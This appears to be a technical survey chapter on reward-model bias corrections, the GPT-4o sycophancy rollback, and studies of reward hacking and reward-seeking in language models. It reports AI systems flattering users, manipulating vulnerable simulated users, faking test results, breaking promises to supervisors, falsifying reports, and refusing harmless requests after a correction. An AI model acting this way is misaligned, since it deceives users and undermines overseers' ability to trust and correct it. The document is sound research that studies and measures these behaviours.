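| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
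|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length helps when the policy's longer answers tend to be worse and hurts when they tend to be better. The audit set doesn't show which kind of policy the developer has. Confidence falls in the second and third cases, but it would rise if its correlation with length were −0.5, and the proof would still work.

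The theorem shows that audit results can mislead, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models. Accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results after best-of-$n$ and 0.61 with results after PPO. The benchmark was informative in both cases, but it didn't determine how well the policy did.

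The proof also relies on the audit set differing from the reference policy's answers. A developer who draws the audit set from the reference policy and knows $\beta$ can estimate what the optimised policy would do by multiplying each answer's weight by $e^{r/\beta}$. This works poorly when optimisation favours answers that are rare in the sample, such as the one-in-10,000 mistake discussed earlier.

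A second theorem shows that measuring both optimised policies is enough to determine the label. The labels are defined by the change in true reward and the changes in spurious features. Each change is a difference between averages over the two policies' answers, so anyone who has those averages can work out the label. The theorem is close to a restatement of the definitions, but it specifies exactly what developers should measure.

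### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues then re-tested two published corrections for length. The first, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), estimates the average score of answers of similar length and subtracts it, without retraining the reward model. The second, the probe method of Fein and colleagues, removes a direction from the reward model's hidden state. Fein and Lamparth worked on both the probe paper and the re-test.

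The re-test used the same five reward models as Fein and colleagues' paper. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, before and after the correction. The prompts were open-ended requests from AlpacaEval and mathematics problems from GSM8K.

Across all the AlpacaEval answers together, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-$n$ compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, and correlations within prompts can be quite different.

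For example, suppose two answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and score 0 and 1. Two answers to another prompt have 300 and 400 words and score 5 and 6. Within each prompt, 100 extra words add one point. The best straight line through all four answers rises by 2.2 points per 100 words, because it also reflects the difference in scores between the prompts. Subtracting this line removes the overall correlation between length and score, but within each prompt, 100 extra words now lower the score by 1.2 points.

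The next table shows the average correlation between score and length within AlpacaEval prompts. The length-adjusted win rates compare the answers selected after each correction with those selected before it.

| Reward model | Original correlation | After calibration | After probe correction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
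| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration reversed the preference for length in all three Skywork models, and three of the five reward models ended up with a stronger length bias than they started with. On GSM8K, calibration strengthened the preference for long answers in all four newer reward models, and accuracy with the Allen Institute model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

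The probe correction weakened the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval in every reward model, and the win rate rose in four of them. With the Allen Institute model, it reduced the correlation almost to zero but produced the lowest win rate in the table. Calibration gave the smallest Skywork model the strongest bias against length, yet its win rate rose slightly. So even the within-prompt correlation doesn't reliably predict whether a correction improves the selected answers.

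Most of these win rates are within two points of 50%, and adjusting for length doesn't fully remove length's influence on the judge. The re-test also used best-of-64 without training a policy, and tried only one calibration strength. Huang and colleagues got better results in their own experiments, where training on calibrated scores raised length-adjusted win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points, according to Lamparth and colleagues. Neither set of experiments tracked enough other features to show whether the corrections caused substitution.

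### What 30 published works measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference training and found none with enough evidence to establish a successful correction by their definition. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the re-tests above. One of the five, by Park and colleagues, added a length penalty to a method that trains directly on comparisons. In one setting, the win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to 45%.

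Another twelve reported a rise in true reward but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the true reward after optimisation. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimised policy's answers. Some of these corrections may well have succeeded, but the published results are not enough to establish that.

*Patterning in Practice*, one of the thirteen, applied a correction that gave less weight to training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. As a side effect, the retrained reward model favoured short refusals of harmless requests, and its accuracy on one benchmark set of easy safety questions fell by 44 percentage points.

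### What measuring the optimised policy can miss

Someone has to list the features in advance, and a policy may exploit one that nobody listed. Lamparth and colleagues cite an automated audit, by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, of the reward model they used for training. It found that the reward model scored responses higher for triple spaces between words, which few developers would have thought to list, and for invented quotations from named officials, while a language-model judge marked responses down for both.

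Researchers also have to estimate the true reward. If Lamparth and colleagues had used only MMLU, they would have concluded that the penalty shortened answers without reducing accuracy. A judge that shares the reward model's errors could make a similar mistake, and so can a gold model.

Averages can hide changes as well. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right and it states 80% confidence in all of them. After a correction, it states 65% confidence in the right answers and 95% in the wrong ones. Average confidence is still 80%, but AUROC would fall from 0.5 to 0 because the policy is now more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one.

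### A procedure for measuring drift after optimisation

The two theorems and the experiments support the following procedure for testing a correction.

1. **List the measurements before training.** Name the targeted feature, the other features that might change, and the test of true reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore also favour endorsement, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

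2. **Check the scale of the scores.** Record the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of answers before and after the correction. If it has changed, rescale the corrected scores to match. Otherwise the correction also makes optimisation stronger or weaker.

3. **Optimise two policies.** Start both from the same reference policy, and use the original score for one and the corrected score for the other. Keep the prompts and settings the same and repeat with several seeds. Best-of-$n$ is a cheaper substitute, but it may not produce the same changes as training.

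4. **Measure the answers of both policies.** Collect answers to new prompts and measure every listed feature and the true reward. Use known answers, people, or a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria. Count refusals and unreadable answers separately.

5. **Calculate the changes and their uncertainty.** Subtract each average under the original score from the average under the corrected one. Treat a change smaller than the noise as unresolved, and check measures such as AUROC for changes that averages would miss.

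6. **If the true reward didn't rise, try weaker corrections.** Repeat the test with, for example, a quarter, half and three-quarters of the correction. If one of these beats the original score, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction may be removing something useful along with the bias.

7. **Change the starting conditions.** Repeat the test with a reference policy from another model family. If the correction was fitted to an audit set, refit it on a second one with different annotators. Report each result separately, because a correction that works for one policy may harm another.

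## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: what user approval came to reward

In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' approval to the training of its chatbot, ChatGPT. The resulting version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, just after the withdrawal and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

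### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

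The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, so the April update had strengthened an existing tendency. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them.

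OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several weighted reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model uses memory and included fresher data.

### What the tests before release showed

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test abilities such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. Those with the new version seemed to like it and, according to four employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.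 OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results and later called this "the wrong call".

The two sources disagree about how clear the warnings were. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

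The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward signal because both depended on users' approval. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in such a test whether or not its advice has improved.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early.

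### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

OpenAI's second post is careful about how certain it is of each part of the explanation:

| Statement | How OpenAI presents it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Fact |
| Changes that looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together | "Early assessment" |
| The changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check | Belief |
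| User feedback amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers | Likely |
| Memory can make sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI was less cautious in its first post, where it attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

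OpenAI has not published the reward model, its scores or the weights, and neither post reports training the same model without the approval signal. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much of the rise in reward came from agreement. They also can't tell whether the approval signal caused most of the problem by rewarding agreement, or whether the other changes would have weakened the primary signal enough to cause it anyway.

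### Why the weights do not show what a sum rewards

A made-up example shows how adding a signal can weaken another one that nobody has changed. Let $q$ be an answer's quality and $a$ how strongly it agrees with the user. The primary signal is $q - 0.2a$, so it penalises agreement slightly, and the approval signal is just $a$. If approval has weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the total is

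$$r = (1 - w)(q - 0.2a) + w\,a = (1 - w)\,q + (1.2w - 0.2)\,a$$

Suppose quality and agreement are independent and normally distributed among the reference policy's answers, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1. By the covariance identity, each average changes by its coefficient times its variance times the optimisation strength $t$. With $t = 1$, the results are:

| Weight of approval | Total | Change in quality | Change in agreement |
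|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $q - 0.20a$ | +0.040 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | $0.9q - 0.08a$ | +0.036 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 | $0.8q + 0.04a$ | +0.032 | +0.04 |
| 0.3 | $0.7q + 0.16a$ | +0.028 | +0.16 |

Agreement starts to rise once approval has more than a sixth of the weight. In the last row the primary signal still has 70% of the weight, but agreement accounts for 57% of the rise in the total. If the standard deviation of agreement across the policy's answers were lower, at 0.2, agreement would account for only about 5% of the rise under the same signals and weights. Quality improves in every row, so a test that measured only quality would not reveal the problem.

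*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained on competition mathematics. The model earned one point for a correct answer and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens, which was much easier to achieve. With equal weights, GRPO training cut the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult contest, from 85.6% to 2.1%, while accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by less than half a percentage point, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it.

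Giving the length point only to correct answers worked better. Accuracy then reached 53.3%, or 57.7% when Liu and colleagues also put the rewards on a common scale before adding them. This works when software can check correctness, but most personal advice has no equivalent check.

Summing correlated signals causes a further problem, because the sum counts the variation they share once for each signal (Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe, 2026, *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*). If $\Sigma$ is the signals' correlation matrix, the weights on their uncorrelated components are $\Sigma^{1/2} w$ instead of the chosen weights $w$. For two signals with a correlation of 0.6, chosen weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.82 and 0.44. Correcting for this can also cause problems. When two rewards were nearly identical, the correction drove down the one with the smaller weight.

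The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI later scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. The average sycophancy score on an offline test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users. The system card doesn't say whether the same grader supplied both the training signal and the test results. If it did, some of the improvement could come from exploiting the grader's mistakes.

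### Where the preference for agreement comes from

Researchers had found signs of this preference in human judgments before the incident. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 23 features in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset, then used regression to predict from those labels which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

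Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the user's mistake, the correction usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because they had used a similar reward model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts.

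Best-of-$n$ with Claude 2's reward model made answers less likely to repeat users' mistakes, but Claude 2 repeated them more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. The two experiments used different starting policies and prompts.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain such differences with a version of the covariance identity. Under weak optimisation, agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common if, among the reference policy's answers, those that agree with the belief score higher on average than those that correct it. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits annotators' choices exactly, this gap in average score equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one.

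Weak optimisation can therefore make agreement rarer even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose they win 60% of the time in 90% of pairings and 1% of the time in the other 10%, where the agreement is absurd. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 = -0.09$, so agreement becomes slightly rarer.

To measure the gap, Shapira and colleagues took a set of prompts in which the user suggested or defended a mistake, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-$n$ sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The average rate of sycophancy over all prompts could therefore change little even while the rate rose on a large minority of them.

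They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops optimisation from increasing it on a given prompt:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{t} \log \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{tr} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{tr} \mid \text{corrects}]}\right\}$$

The penalty depends on $t$, so a penalty chosen for light training may be too weak for heavier training. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with it.

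Other evidence suggests that reward models are only part of the cause. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) compared a chatbot before and after reinforcement learning with the Starling reward model and found only a slight increase in sycophantic feedback on poems. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. Even the pretrained models moved towards an answer suggested in the user's question. Giving up a correct answer after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" mostly appeared at later stages. In the Tülu 3 models, this was most common after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers without any reward model, and training on preferences then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 models, it increased at every stage.

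### When users rate answers to their own questions

With thumbs-up ratings, unlike most preference data, the person who asked the question also judges the answer. Someone who believes a false claim may rate an answer highly because it supports that claim. Sharma and colleagues' annotators judged answers to misconceptions attributed to somebody else. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic models, but haven't tested this. If they are right, results from paid annotators would underestimate the risk from a signal like OpenAI's.

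Users also differ in how they respond to flattery and manipulation. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest. An A/B test that reported average approval could miss this manipulation.

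### The goblins: a habit traced to a reward signal

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives more direct evidence about a reward signal than either post on sycophancy. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI later found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

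OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers containing these words higher. Like the earlier comparisons of long and short answers, this shows only a correlation, because OpenAI doesn't report rescoring the same answers with only those words replaced.

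Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but goblin mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Some of the model's answers became examples for later supervised fine-tuning, which could strengthen the habit even after the reward was gone. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

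## Working back from the trained model to what its reward signal taught

OpenAI could trace the goblins to one personality's reward because it had the reward signal and could score answers with it. Outsiders usually have only the models. If they can sample answers from a model before and after training, they can calculate what reward would account for the difference. The result describes what the policy learned, which can differ from what the signal rewarded, and it doesn't show what the policy aims at.

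### The implicit reward

To compare Gemma with Llama, Christian and colleagues took the logarithm of the exponential policy's formula and solved it for the score. The same step works for one model before and after training:

$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the trained policy's probabilities add up to 1. The first term is the implicit reward. An answer whose probability doubled during training has an implicit reward of $\beta \log 2$, and one whose probability halved has an implicit reward of $-\beta \log 2$. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation uses this term as the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

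The second term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so an outsider can't recover it from the two policies. Nor can they recover $\beta$, because doubling both the score and $\beta$ produces the same policy. If they don't already know $\beta$, they can recover only $r/\beta$. For answers that neither policy ever gives, they can't recover the score at all.

More seriously, the formula assumes training found the best policy for its objective. Any trained policy is the best one for its own implicit reward, however badly training went. The next table returns to the earlier example, in which training stalls on a mediocre answer. It uses the same scores and starting probabilities, with $\beta = 0.2$, and compares the exponential policy with a made-up stalled one.

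| Answer | Score | Before training | Exponential policy | Its implicit reward | Stalled policy | Its implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 1% | 8.3% | 0.42 | 0.5% | −0.14 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 30% | 91.7% | 0.22 | 95% | 0.23 |
| Poor | −1.0 | 69% | 0.026% | −1.58 | 4.5% | −0.55 |

For the exponential policy, every implicit reward is 0.58 below the score, so the differences between answers' implicit rewards exactly match the differences between their scores. For the stalled policy, the mediocre answer has a higher implicit reward than the best one, even though the best answer's score was always higher.

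The implicit reward also reflects everything that changed between the two models. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined a new reward signal with fresher data and a different use of memory, so the ratio of the two models' probabilities would reflect all three.

### Recovering a reward from sampled answers

Calculating the implicit reward directly requires the probability that each model gives to an answer, which outsiders may not have. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, estimate it from sampled answers alone. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained policy and four from the reference policy. They then train a separate network to pick out the trained policy's answer. The network gives each answer $y_i$ a number $R(x, y_i)$ and picks it with probability

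$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x, y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x, y_j)}}$$

Suppose the trained policy hedges in 40% of its answers and the reference policy in 10%. We see one answer from each, without being told which is which, and only one hedges. The probability that the hedged answer came from the trained policy and the other from the reference policy is $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$, and the probability of the reverse is $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$. The odds are therefore six to one that the trained policy wrote the hedged answer, and a network that predicts these odds correctly must score that answer $\log 6$, or about 1.8, above the other. In general, the optimal score for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, plus a constant for each prompt. This is the implicit reward divided by $\beta$. Beigi and colleagues call the method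 contrastive inverse reinforcement learning.

They next train a sparse autoencoder on the network's last hidden state to split each answer's score into contributions from separate features, as in SARM. The autoencoder's training loss also penalises errors in the reconstructed score.

Finally, they look for the features responsible for reward hacking. This step needs about 100 to 500 answers that someone has already labelled as hacked. For each feature, they compare its average contribution on these answers, $\bar H_i$, with the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its contribution on ordinary answers:

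$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A feature is flagged if its index $H_i$ is above 2 and $\bar H_i$ is positive. For example, suppose offers of further help contribute 0.4 on hacked answers, against an ordinary mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The index is 3, so the feature is flagged. Correctness might contribute more, at 1.2, but if its ordinary mean is 1.1 and its standard deviation is 0.4, its index is only 0.25 and it is not flagged.

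The index can also flag features unrelated to hacking. If most of the labelled answers were about law, a feature for legal vocabulary could pass the significance test that Beigi and colleagues use, because the test only checks whether random samples of ordinary answers would produce an index as high.

### How well the method recovered known rewards

Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on five known reward models. For each one, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the known reward, then rebuilt the reward from the answers of the original and trained models. The rank correlation between the rebuilt and known rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The two rewards agreed on which of two answers was better in 84% to 88% of pairs. About 91% of the answers in the top tenth by one reward, where exploitation is most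 likely, were also in the top tenth by the other.

They then trained a new policy on each rebuilt reward. GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the original trained policy 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. In a separate comparison, the untrained model won only 18% of the time. These win rates are more informative than the KL divergence from the original policy. The paper also emphasises that the new policy's divergence was small, at 0.024, but the untrained model's was only 0.046.

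The flagged features fit the kinds of hacking in the examples. The 22 features flagged for length fell, by GPT-4o's labels, into wordiness, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. The 19 flagged for overcautious refusals included stock refusals and hedging. Subtracting the flagged features' contributions during further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

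All these tests used policies trained on one known reward model, with the starting policy available for comparison. They don't show how well the method would separate the effects of several reward signals, or the effects of a reward signal from those of changes in training data. The method also needs labelled examples, which Beigi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, because a developer can only label kinds of hacking that somebody has noticed.

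### A model that acts on what it has read about reward models

A model can also change its behaviour in ways the reward signal never reinforced, because of what it has learned about that signal. In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a language model to demonstrate this. They trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's behaviour came to follow what the documents said about reward models more generally.

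Suppose the documents say that reward models give higher scores to answers with bullet points and rhymes, but training then rewards only bullet points. If the model also starts to rhyme, rhyming answers have become more likely, so they have a high implicit reward. A developer who took the implicit reward as a description of the training signal would search the reward model for a preference for rhyme and find none.

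Marks and colleagues had teams of auditors try to uncover the hidden biases. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work. Their method could give auditors a place to start. It runs the original and fine-tuned models over ordinary web text and, at each position, compares their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. Apart from a constant at each position, the difference in logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and therefore the implicit reward of each possible next token with $\beta$ set to 1. The method then lists the tokens that most often show the largest increases.

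A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes, for example, may give "cake" a higher probability even in unrelated text. On models with injected biases, one pass over the text found tokens related to about a third of the biases. But the method detects whatever fine-tuning changed, including accidental changes. In a model trained without any reward on false facts about cakes and computer code, one group of tokens consisted almost entirely of capitalised word fragments, because the training documents had headings in capitals.

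### Is reward what a trained model aims at?

Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target. On this view, training on a reward signal need not make a model pursue reward, although the rhyming model could suggest otherwise. The training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computation led to a rewarded action. That computation might be "add another example" or "check the arithmetic", and need not refer to reward. Højmark and colleagues, citing Turner, write that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing the concept of reward.

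Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the policy with the highest reward, but only if the algorithm updates every situation, including those the agent would otherwise avoid. In value iteration, for example, the algorithm estimates how valuable each situation is. It repeatedly passes the value of a highly rewarded situation back to the situations that lead to it, until every path to the reward has a high value. By contrast, a person who expects a drug to be intensely rewarding can decide never to try it, and then its reward never reinforces anything. Training a language model is more like the second case, because it can reinforce only the answers that the policy gives.

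Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, an online post by a co-author of Højmark and colleagues' paper, separates reward-seeking from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would be rewarded and acts on the conclusion. Either can occur without the other:

| | Doesn't reason about reward | Reasons about reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Does what the designers intended** | Solves a coding task without considering how it will be graded | Could fake the test results, but expects the grader to notice and so writes a real solution |
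| **Does something unintended that scores well** | Steers a boat in circles in a video game because this earns points | Fakes the test results because it expects to get away with it |

A model can learn the length exploitation that Singhal and colleagues measured without reasoning about reward, because longer answers scored higher and training made them more common. The two models in the top row are harder to tell apart because they write the same code, so comparing their answers before and after training would give the same implicit reward for both.

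### Why training might still produce reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues, replying to Turner, accept that reward only strengthens computations, but point out that "work out what the grader wants and do it" is itself a computation. They expect training to strengthen it because it scores well in almost any environment.

The covariance identity shows when this should happen. Suppose a proportion $p$ of a policy's answers involve this kind of reasoning. As optimisation gets stronger, $p$ changes at the rate

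$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(1 - p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where $\bar r_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ are the average scores of answers with and without it. If $p$ is zero, it stays at zero, as Turner's argument suggests. If the policy already gets full marks by ordinary means, the difference in scores is zero and reasoning about the grader gains nothing. It spreads only if the policy sometimes does it and it pays better than what the policy would otherwise do.

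*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that training on more diverse environments makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough.

Here is a simpler illustration of the idea. Suppose that for each kind of task there is a habit that always succeeds, and that reasoning about the grader also always succeeds but starts out 100 times rarer. Spending the whole training budget on a behaviour multiplies its odds by 400. What a policy learns about the grader on one kind of task carries over to all the others, but a habit helps only with its own kind. With $K$ kinds of task, each habit gets only $1/K$ of the training, so the final ratio of grader reasoning to habit is

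$$\frac{1}{100} \times 400^{\,1 - 1/K}$$

With one kind of task, grader reasoning remains 100 times rarer than the habit. With two, it is five times rarer, and with ten it is about twice as common. This result depends on assuming that grader reasoning carries over completely between kinds of task and that habits don't carry over at all. But some habits, such as checking one's work, would also carry over, and developers would want them to.

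*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures in real training runs and identifying which make a trait more or less common. The researchers, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several training pipelines and models. They hope that measurements will give researchers common ground for comparing and testing the qualitative arguments that now dominate discussion of how traits spread. Turner's argument and the replies to it are arguments of that kind.

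### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts from two versions of OpenAI's o3, on tests designed to bring it out. But a transcript may omit beliefs that affect the model's behaviour and include others that don't. The researchers therefore define reward-seeking by how much changing a model's beliefs about the grader changes its behaviour.

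To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents described only what the grader rewards and never showed an AI model complying, so the model had no examples of the behaviour to copy.

The first attempts failed because some models trained to please one particular authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, changed their behaviour by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. Their written reasoning showed that they inferred one authority's preferences from another's. For example, after reading that EU law favoured a certain coding style, a model inferred that OpenAI's leadership would favour it too. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users might adopt the grader's preferred style because it assumes users like it.

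The solution was to set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style $f$ and users prefer the alternative. Another copy learns the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies use style $f$, the measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta_f = \log \frac{R_1}{1 - R_1} - \log \frac{R_2}{1 - R_2}$$

A positive value means the model follows the grader more than the users. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither choice made the code better. The other authorities were OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented EU regulations.

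Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right authority in most tests. The exception was the version trained to please users, which seemed to follow the grader slightly more than users in three of the four coding tests. The researchers think this version had learned its goal less thoroughly, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

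### Later versions of o3 followed the grader more

The main experiment used four versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader rose during the run, whether the documents set the grader against users, leadership or EU law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so it is unlikely that later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests, and results on the other two were mixed.

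Another test measured honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the earliest and latest versions of the model broke the promise.

| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
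| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.75 | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task. The large gap therefore comes mostly from the second row, where learning that the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its promise. A developer who saw only that row would think the late version was the more honest of the two. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

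Training a model to exploit flawed tests also made it more sensitive to the grader. Højmark and colleagues measured this in two models that others had trained to reward-hack. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

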